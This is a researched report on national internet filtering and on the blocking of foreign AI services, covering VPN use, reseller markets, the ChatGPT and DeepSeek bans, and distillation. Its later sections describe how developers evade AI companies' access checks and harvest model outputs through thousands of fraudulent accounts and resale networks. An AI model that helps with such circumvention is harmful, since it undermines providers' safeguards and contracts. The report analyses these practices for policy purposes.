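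Demand for blocked sites can also change. Chen and Yang encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Newsletters describing blocked sites had little effect on what students read, but four quizzes led many to visit the paper's site for the first time. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which could be found on the paper's front page. The students kept reading after the payments stopped, and at the end of the experiment about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

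Suddenly blocking a service can have a similar effect. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, more people sought tools to get around the firewall, and some of them then visited other blocked sites such as Twitter, according to research that Chen and Yang cite. People are more likely to miss a service they have lost than one they have never used.

During the annual meeting of the National People's Congress each March, the government temporarily disrupts some VPN services. Chen and Yang infer that it could do so all year but holds back because many businesses, especially foreign ones, need the connections. How many people get past the firewall therefore depends on government policy as well as the relay operators' skill.

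### Russia: blocking people's everyday apps

Russia started from a more open internet and has blocked services that tens of millions of people already used. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) explains that a 2017 law allowed VPNs only if they blocked the same sites as Russian network operators, though it exempted the authorities, as well as companies that needed open access for technical reasons. After Russia failed to block Telegram in 2018, another law required every operator to install filtering boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls.

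These boxes inspect traffic patterns, so Roskomnadzor can block a whole method of disguising traffic instead of blocking servers one by one. It moved to this approach after 2024. Late in 2025 it disrupted one of the most advanced methods, but most VPN providers stayed in service by sending their customers new settings. The boxes also run short of capacity when traffic is heavy, which sometimes makes blocked sites reachable. Mediazona cites a government plan to multiply their capacity by two and a half by 2030, for about $186 million. The latest three-year budget includes a record 60 billion roubles for filtering, according to Meduza.

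The government has also made VPNs inconvenient to use. In March 2026 the Digital Development Ministry gave more than twenty large internet companies until 15 April to start turning away anyone using a VPN. Companies that refused could lose their official accreditation and their place on the government's whitelist. OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) reports that banks, shops and the state services portal were among those that complied. A company can often recognise a VPN by comparing the customer's IP address with lists of Russian addresses and known relay addresses, or by having its app contact one Russian and one foreign site and compare the results.

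This method doesn't require the state to find the relay. At any given moment, the user has to choose between a bank account and a blocked app. Some people send only certain apps through the VPN. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) describes others who carry two phones. Apple has helped the government by removing many VPN apps from its Russian store.

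Russia has begun whitelisting on mobile networks. The authorities regularly shut down mobile internet in parts of the country, citing Ukrainian drones, and only approved services keep working. The whitelist had 57 sites when the government introduced it in September 2025, including state media, large banks, shops and the state-backed messenger Max. In March 2026 central Moscow went without ordinary mobile internet for nearly three weeks. The whitelist also gives the security services leverage. Banks that refused to install interception equipment for the FSB, the domestic security agency, were left off it.

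Estimates of how many Russians use VPNs vary with the method. ZaTelekom, an independent project, estimates the number of users from the volume of internet searches about VPNs. Its estimate for April 2026 was up to 66 million, or more than 45% of the population, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. Surveys by the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, and two others produced slightly lower figures. CEPA puts regular users at 30–40%. OSW, a Polish research institute, says that at least 40% use VPNs but does not explain its method.

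A model based on searches may show growth in VPN use when Roskomnadzor blocks a popular VPN, only because its customers are searching for a replacement. Survey respondents may hide a habit that the state disapproves of, and surveys also need to distinguish daily users from people who tried a VPN last year. But all the estimates suggest that a much larger share of internet users rely on such tools in Russia than in China, where the best figure Chen and Yang had, from a 2012 report for the US Congress, put regular buyers at 1–8% of internet users.

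The difference probably comes more from users' habits than from engineering. Most Chinese internet users grew up with domestic services and never depended on foreign ones. Russians were already using Instagram, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram when their government began restricting such platforms. During the first weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government blocked some platforms but left others open, and people used the open ones to learn how to reach the blocked ones.

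Russia's block on Telegram reduced the app's reach, but it mainly drove away the audience that the government had least reason to worry about. In early April 2026 only 5% of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded, according to OSW. By July the share of Russians who got news from Telegram channels had fallen by half, to about a tenth, according to the Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). CEPA reports that independent news outlets on Telegram lost 12–16% of their traffic after the block, while pro-government channels lost as much as 40%. People who sought out independent news were more willing to go to some trouble to keep reading it.

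The restrictions have also hurt businesses. In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies called the effects on their operations critical or significant. The government postponed a planned charge on foreign mobile traffic above 15 gigabytes a month until after September's parliamentary elections. After the elections, ten VPN services reported tighter blocking within a single week, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026).

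The ministry's next goal is to block VPNs with 95% effectiveness, using AI to recognise them. A draft national plan for adopting AI by 2030 includes the same measure, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper Kommersant. How much this would achieve depends on what the 95% refers to. If 95% of VPN services stop working, a determined user needs only one of the other 5%. Someone who tries *n* services, each with an independent 5% chance of working, will find at least one with probability

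1 − 0.95^*n*.

If each service has a 5% chance of getting through the filter, and the chances are independent, a user who tries ten services has a 40% chance of finding one that works, and a user who tries twenty has a 64% chance. In practice, many services use the same methods and fail together, so trying more of them may help less than these figures suggest. Still, a filter that stops almost all users who give up after one attempt can be only a nuisance to those who keep trying.

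### Iran: closing the gateway

Iran has gone furthest. Nearly all of its international internet traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, so the government can shut off foreign connections from a single point. It also runs a domestic network, the National Information Network, which can keep Iranian banks, government offices and websites working during a shutdown.

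Iran's foreign traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and had almost stopped by 18:45, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). The gateway continued to announce routes to Iranian addresses but silently discarded packets sent to them, so the country appeared connected to monitoring systems that track only the announcements. In the 2019 shutdown, by contrast, the share of Iranian address blocks visible in the world's routing tables fell from 85% to 55%.

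*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the shutdowns from outside the country by counting hosts (computers with Iranian addresses that responded to scans). About 935,000 were visible before the January shutdown.

| | January shutdown | Spring shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the scan data | 8 to 25 January | 1 March to 26 May |
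| Setting | Protests | War with the United States and Israel |
| Visible hosts near the lowest point | About 19,000 (2% of the baseline) | 10,000 to 11,000 (1%) |
| Domestic network | Disrupted at first | Mostly available |

Other monitors count the spring shutdown as 88 days instead of 86 because they start from 28 February, when most users lost access around midday. The scans showed the full collapse a day later.

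The 1% of hosts that stayed visible were machines that could be reached from abroad, so the figure does not show how many Iranians were still online. Most of the hosts behind the gateway that stayed reachable were infrastructure, such as the core of the mobile network, hosting companies and the gateway itself. Some of the other visible hosts were never behind the gateway. The content network ArvanCloud, for instance, was reachable almost entirely through servers abroad.

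Host counts became even less reliable after the restoration. They climbed to about 3.6 times the original baseline because equipment at Iran's gateway was sending fake replies for addresses, many of which had no computer behind them. Traffic is a better guide. By 28 May it had returned to only about 60% of its level before January, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), and many people who could connect again still could not load much.

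The government never closed the network to everyone. After the January shutdown it allowed a short list of foreign services, including Google Search, Gmail, the app stores, ChatGPT and GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. Total traffic was then about a quarter of its earlier level. According to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), the government officially introduced "Internet Pro" in April, which gave approved businesses and state users access to the foreign internet while the public remained on the domestic network. Other favoured users had "white" SIM cards that bypassed the filter.

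Everyone else had to pay a great deal or do without. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) draws on interviews with ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users during and just after the war. In the first week or two, only people such as journalists and those with institutional ties seemed to have fairly open access. Sellers then offered special connection settings for 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte, 40 to 70 times the earlier price of getting past the filter. Payande thinks these connections may have relied on a few controlled gateways, in which case people with privileged access were probably selling it on. Ten interviews cannot establish a national average, but they show that a market continued through the shutdown.

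Starlink, the American satellite internet service, avoids the gateway because its terminals connect directly to satellites. Terminals that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries sold in Iran for up to $2,000. Using one was a crime, and the authorities also jammed the signals. A jammer overpowers the satellites' weak signals only within its range, so blocking the service across a country the size of Iran would take a very large number of jammers. For most households, price and fear of arrest were probably bigger obstacles than jamming.

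The fact-checking organisation FactNameh estimated that the spring shutdown cost about $40 million a day, IODA reports, which comes to $3.4 billion over 86 days. The total is rough because nobody can cleanly separate the shutdown's damage from the war's. In a national survey that the president's office published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported lower income or harm to businesses, and only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

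The government was divided over ending the shutdown. A new presidential committee voted 9 to 2 on 25 May to restore access. The next day an administrative court ordered a halt to the committee's decisions, but the restoration went ahead. Internet Pro was reportedly still on sale to some customers afterwards.

### What this means for AI

The three countries differ most in how much a user has to want access before the effort is worthwhile.

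| | China | Russia in 2026 | Iran, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter blocks | Listed sites and relays it recognises | The same, plus everything off the whitelist during mobile shutdowns | Almost all foreign traffic |
| Price of getting through | About $3 a month | Repeated searches for a working VPN, and often a second phone | 40 to 70 times the earlier price, or an illegal satellite terminal |
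| Who gets through | People who want foreign services enough to pay | Roughly 30–45% of the population | Approved users, and others with money or contacts |
| Main cost to the state | Slow foreign connections for businesses | Disrupted payments, transport and sales | About $40 million a day |

A government can probably limit the public's use of a foreign AI service with a filter like China's, especially if it blocks the service early and a good domestic one is available, because many people will use whatever works without effort. Russia's experience suggests that blocking becomes harder once a service is part of people's work or social life, and this matters more for AI as people come to depend on particular models.

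Text-based AI is also harder to restrict by slowing connections or raising the price of data. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes. Even if the web page and encryption increase that to 50 kilobytes, a gigabyte carries 20,000 answers. At Iran's highest black-market price, each answer would have cost 350 rials, far less than one US cent. An hour of high-definition video uses about 2.25 gigabytes and would have cost 9 to 16 million rials. Russia's planned charge above 15 gigabytes a month would similarly affect people who watch foreign video long before it affected people who only type questions to a chatbot. AI agents that exchange images or large files would use more data.

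Filters are even less suited to keeping out a model whose weights are available abroad. Downloading a 2-terabyte model with a trillion weights into China would cost about $32 and take 34 hours at the airports' median price of $16 a terabyte and median speed of 132 megabits per second. After that, neither the user nor anyone who copies the file inside the country needs the foreign connection.

A filter has the same weakness when a state uses it to keep its own models in the country. Iran's shutdown might have delayed an ordinary person trying to send out a file of that size. But the people most likely to have access to valuable weights work for large companies, universities or the government, the groups that had Internet Pro or white SIM cards.

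China, Russia and Iran have all made exceptions to their internet restrictions. China tolerates the connections that businesses need. Russia has exempted some company networks from its VPN rules since 2017, proposed a separate whitelist for corporate VPNs in 2026, and announced a state-run VPN for computing professionals. These exceptions also let the state watch the people who use them. Russia now plans to put corporate networks under FSB oversight, and one Iranian pilot required applicants to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and sign a promise not to misuse the connection.

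Monitored access may deter an engineer from copying a secret abroad, because investigators could trace the transfer. But it does little to stop the engineer from reading foreign research or using a foreign model for approved work, which is the reason for granting access. To cut its AI developers off from foreign AI, a government would have to withdraw access from people whose work it wants to continue. Iran did not do so even after the January shutdown, when it left ChatGPT and GitHub on its short list of permitted services.

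## Country blocks on AI services

People can lose access to a foreign AI service because their own government bans it or the company that runs it refuses to serve them. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. OpenAI has kept ChatGPT out of China, Russia and Iran since launching it in November 2022, and Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China or Russia.

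A government can order network operators to block an AI service, but it then has to find every route people might use to reach the service. The company that runs the service can close an account without controlling the network, but it usually knows much less than a government about who is using that account.

Chinese users face both kinds of block. According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), American companies do most of the blocking in practice, because the Chinese government has shown little interest in keeping developers away from American models.

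### What the companies check

OpenAI at first required users to have an internet address and a telephone number in a permitted country to open a ChatGPT account (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*). Anthropic also asks for a foreign credit card with a matching billing address.

In September 2025 Anthropic began barring companies controlled by unsupported countries such as China, wherever the companies operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. Anthropic said that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they had been getting access through foreign subsidiaries.

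Ownership can be hard to establish. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Chinese company controls both businesses, but multiplying the two stakes gives it only 36% of the software firm. Anthropic's wider wording about control would still exclude the firm, but only if Anthropic knew about the arrangement.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

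| Check | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the connection seems to come from | A user behind a relay in another country |
| Telephone number | That someone had a permitted number at sign-up | Who uses the account later |
| Card and billing address | Who pays | A reseller paying for others |
| Ownership | Which country controls a corporate customer | Hidden owners, and anyone using a personal account |
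| Photo ID and selfie | That a real person opened the account | Other people using it afterwards |

Most of these checks apply to the account, which can pass to someone else. They also miss some users, such as Qian, who was still using Claude in mainland China through a VPN without having to prove her identity.

### ChatGPT in restricted countries in 2023

Bao and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenAI's early checks had stopped scientists from using ChatGPT. They had no account records, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before formal publication. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers then ran the classifier on about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine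 and 106,000 in other fields, mainly computer science, physics and mathematics.

By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints. The rate was 22.3% for China and 11.1% for countries with legal access. According to the paper's summary, use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which could mean a relative difference or a gap in percentage points.

The 7.7% figure only fits the others if it means percentage points. A relative increase of 7.7% would put restricted countries at about 11.9%. But more than 80% of their preprints came from China, and its papers alone would bring the average to at least 0.8 × 22.3%, or 17.8%. A gap of 7.7 points gives 18.8%, which is above that minimum.

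The gap also varied by field and over time. After controlling for month and broad subject, Bao and colleagues found that use in restricted countries was 7.9 points higher in biology and medicine but only 2.2 points higher in other fields. They found no significant difference in the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major rival.

The classifier detects polished text, not access to ChatGPT. A Chinese scientist could have asked a colleague abroad or an editing company to polish the text. Scientists in English-speaking countries may have used ChatGPT for programming instead, which would not show in an abstract. Rival chatbots could account for some of the later cases, although they were much less popular and mostly had similar restrictions. Since one short session is enough to polish an abstract, the results are weak evidence of whether a laboratory could rely on ChatGPT every day.

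A comparison between countries also can't show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them. If the figure would have been 40%, the block cut their use almost in half. Bao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. This check is sensible but rough, because these countries may differ in pressure to publish or in their mix of research. AI use can vary widely between fields. Liang et al. (2025) later estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of computer science papers but no more than 9% of mathematics papers. In biology and medicine, Bao and colleagues controlled only for whether a preprint belonged to a computational subfield.

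Even so, a rate of 22% in China is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early checks kept nearly all scientists out.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, on privacy grounds. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April, by which time it had responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italians' work with that of other Europeans.

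Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force. They followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban began.

That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered their chance of doing so by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

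The researchers also found signs that Italians were looking for a way around the ban. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and then fell back. Use of bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*.

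| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measures | Chance of publishing a release | Chance of doing any productive work that day, and several measures of quality |
| How it divides users | By whether they list an organisation | By the age of their account |
| Main result | About 50% fewer releases for two business days, among users with an organisation | No significant change in overall output, but different effects by experience |

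In the new version, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (bug reports and change requests), but that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have given less experienced users code with mistakes they could not spot, or may have distracted them.

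The revision no longer uses releases as a separate main measure, so it doesn't prove that they held steady. But the 50% figure rests on a rare event in one group of users over two days, and the revision no longer relies on it. That makes the figure a poor basis for estimating the harm a ban does.

The ban probably kept some people away from ChatGPT for a few days, because otherwise it would not have affected anyone's work. But neither version measures the effect of losing AI altogether, because GitHub's AI coding assistant remained available in Italy during the ban.

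Investors expected the ban to do more damage. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than those of similar European companies during the ban. Losing one chatbot for four weeks could hardly have cost a company that much, so part of the gap may reflect fear of stricter regulation.

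### Buying access from a reseller

The companies' checks have become much stricter since 2023, and a resale market has developed to get around them. The resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations", hold accounts abroad, pass their customers' requests to the AI company and send back the answers. Customers pay in yuan and don't need a VPN or a foreign card. Qian describes students, professors, programmers and companies buying access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price.

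Resellers can undercut the official price by splitting flat-rate subscriptions among customers or collecting free trial credit, and some use stolen cards. They can also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Chinese developers say that some resellers make their real profit by selling customers' questions and the model's answers, although Qian could not verify how common this is. When Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, other suppliers can provide replacements within hours.

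*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 research papers, most of them by authors in places such as China. In the initial sample, drawn from two leading AI conferences in 2024, 21 of the 92 projects that called a commercial model went through a reseller. Circumvention was therefore common even in published research with publicly available code.

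The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services, using a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the model the service claimed to supply. Without DeepSeek's models, which China does not block, the count was 7 of 18. The program wrongly flagged only 3% of genuine models in a separate trial, so its errors probably explain one case at most.

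In four of the mismatches, the answers resembled those of a newer or larger model than the one advertised, from the same company. But two of the three services selling GPT-5 appeared to supply a small Chinese model that anyone can download.

Even a correctly identified model could perform worse through a reseller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the researchers bought access directly from Google. Through the three resellers it scored about 37%, although the identification program identified it correctly each time. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

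Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, and 15 belonged to individuals whose identity customers could not check. Buyers would have had little hope of compensation if something went wrong.

There is much less evidence from Russia. Черкесова reports in *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* that users in Russia and Hong Kong lost access to Claude even through VPNs. Such complaints show that Anthropic blocks some VPN users, but they don't show how many Russians still have access.

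### Why companies depend on permission

Someone who uses a chatbot to polish an abstract can switch resellers if one disappears, but a company that has built a model into its products needs reliable access to that same model. The company may also have to tell customers and regulators who handles customer data. Resellers can read every request, which alone could rule them out for a bank or a ministry.

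Companies with legal departments may also obey a block that their staff could easily get round. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank took Claude off its list of approved tools in Hong Kong because of Anthropic's licensing terms. A rule aimed largely at China therefore also affected employees of an American bank.

Some large Chinese companies seem to have been less cautious. According to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and Anthropic responded by stepping up detection. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure cloud as one of the routes and adds that Anthropic was closing accounts around the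 world.

Other Chinese companies could buy access openly. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they had supplied AI services to the Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The sales were legal because American export controls did not cover these customers in Singapore. Anthropic's ownership test would have excluded all three. A Chinese group with a foreign subsidiary could therefore buy dependable access from one American company while another was closing the group's accounts.

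These blocks probably most restrict businesses that have no foreign subsidiary and too much at stake to trust a reseller, as a Chinese software company might. They are much weaker against a small military or intelligence team that needs only occasional answers, because it can buy access as an individual does.

Permitted access can also end suddenly. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of American export controls and regained it on 1 July. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) argued that the episode would draw the rest of the world's attention to China's open models. Even a short interruption gives foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier.

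### DeepSeek after the bans

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks after it became famous in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in late April. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems.

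These measures differ a great deal in what they stop. Removing an app from a store prevents most new installations but leaves existing copies working, as happened during South Korea's suspension. People may still use the service through a browser. A ban on government devices covers fewer people, but the state owns the machines, can inspect them and can discipline employees who ignore the rule. The narrower ban may achieve more if the worry is that officials will send sensitive information to China.

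There are few good public figures on how much DeepSeek's use fell after these bans. Download counts would be misleading because interest in a new app tends to fade after the first rush, so a drop after a ban may have little to do with the ban. They also leave out people who use DeepSeek's models through other companies. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and cloud providers outside China, including Microsoft, have offered the models on their own servers. An Italian who uses one of those copies sends no data to DeepSeek, which meets the authority's privacy concern, but the Chinese model is still available in Italy.

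## Training a rival model on another model's answers

Some resellers of Claude reportedly make their real profit by selling the questions and answers that pass through their accounts. Developers use such text to train their own models, a technique called distillation. A company can close a foreign developer's account, but it can't take back answers the developer has already saved.

### How distillation works

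The developer of a weaker model (the student) sends a stronger model (the teacher) a large set of questions or tasks, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, just as it first learned from ordinary text.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, in a small project they described in November 2024, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

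In the original form of distillation, the student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American institute Ai2, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies such as Anthropic don't show customers these probabilities, only text. The most useful text is the reasoning that the teacher writes before its final answer, because the answer alone to a hard maths problem teaches the student very little about how to solve the next one.

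Distillation works best for abilities that examples can show, such as how to lay out a proof, when to search the web or how to fix a bug in several steps. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) that it probably helps most when a model enters a new field. Developers have typically used about a million questions with good answers for this stage, which is far too little text to replace the broad knowledge a model gets from its initial training.

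Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. The attempts have to be the student's own, because another model's solutions don't reveal which of the student's habits lead to mistakes. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher either. Lambert says open projects have often got better results from a smaller, less obvious one.

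Much distillation is ordinary business. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and many open models have licences that let anyone distil them. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer for OpenAI asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

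Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. A developer who ignores that restriction breaks a contract, and may also be committing fraud if they use false identities or stolen payment cards to get the answers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had been "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", and employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, The News reported.

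Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

DeepSeek's share was small. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade other answers against a marking scheme, and produce versions of politically sensitive replies that Chinese censors would accept. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

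The developers bought access through resale networks that spread their requests over many accounts and mixed them with unrelated customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The accounts looked suspicious mainly as a group, because hundreds of them sent near-identical requests about the same narrow skill.

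The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
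| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These counts come from logs that only Anthropic holds, and they can change a lot. In June the company had told senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba since April, according to *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* in Tom's Hardware. Either Alibaba's traffic then grew very quickly or Anthropic had missed much of it. Anthropic also supports strict export controls, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese developers depend on American models. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found separate evidence that distillation from American models is common in China.

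Some of the September exchanges began as requests from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days, passed off the answers as its Kimi model's, and kept at least some of them for training. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, so Moonshot's attempt to extract Claude's abilities also sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company.

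### Why a network barrier hardly touches it

The text involved takes up very little space. Suppose that an average exchange is 1,500 tokens long, an assumption since Anthropic has not published the length, and that a token takes about 4 bytes. The February total then comes to

16,000,000 × 1,500 × 4 bytes ≈ 96 gigabytes.

That is about as much data as 43 hours of high-definition video. Someone could download it in under two hours for about $1.50 at the median speed and price of China's paid proxy services.

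Real exchanges may be much longer, especially if they include reasoning or computer code. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the total to between 640 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes. Even the larger amount would take only 27 hours to download and cost about $26. A national filter that allows businesses any use of the foreign internet would be very unlikely to detect this traffic by its volume.

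Generating the answers doesn't take much computing power either. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it generates. If the teacher used a trillion weights for every token, 400 billion tokens would take 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 0.2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. The student's developer gains far more from the training that went into the teacher than from the chips used to generate the answers.

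The student model's developer still needs its own chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer short of chips can neither train a large model nor make full use of the answers it collects. Lambert thinks Anthropic overstates the importance of distillation, but also believes that restricting chip sales would have much more effect than trying to stop distillation.

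### How much of China's progress it explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which calls distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

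The advisory's evidence has problems. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, and neither teacher was available before August 2025. DeepSeek could only have used them for updates, after the period that the agencies give. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, among Moonshot's teachers. Its licence lets anyone build on it, so using it would count as authorised distillation under the definition that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

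The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot sent most of its requests to the older Opus models.

Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of such data for its Olmo 3 model. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to these companies' success, and he expects it to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

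A developer at the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much. They could hire Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies already pay people to do. DeepSeek also showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Both Lambert and the Zyphra developer use distillation in their own work, so they would lose from broad restrictions on it, but they also know from experience how much work remains after collecting the answers.

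*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring the gain. It compares distillation, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two, using several models trained on the same problems. Distillation alone did worse than reinforcement learning in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Reinforcement learning was better at making a model's first answer correct, while distillation was better at raising the share of problems the model could solve at least once in several attempts.

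Those occasional successes matter because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successful attempts. A small amount of distillation can therefore make a large amount of later training productive. Suppose a student makes 64 attempts at a problem and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%, so the student will almost always learn nothing. If a few distilled examples raise its chance per attempt to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success rises to 47%.

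The Zyphra developer accepts that distillation gives a model a useful start but says that getting one is rarely the bottleneck. A company could instead have its model make many more attempts and train it on the few that work, but that would use more compute, which Chinese companies lack. The dispute is largely about how much time and compute a company would need to get the same start without training on an American model's answers, and no published experiment has measured that for a frontier model. Anthropic says it found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has given no figures.

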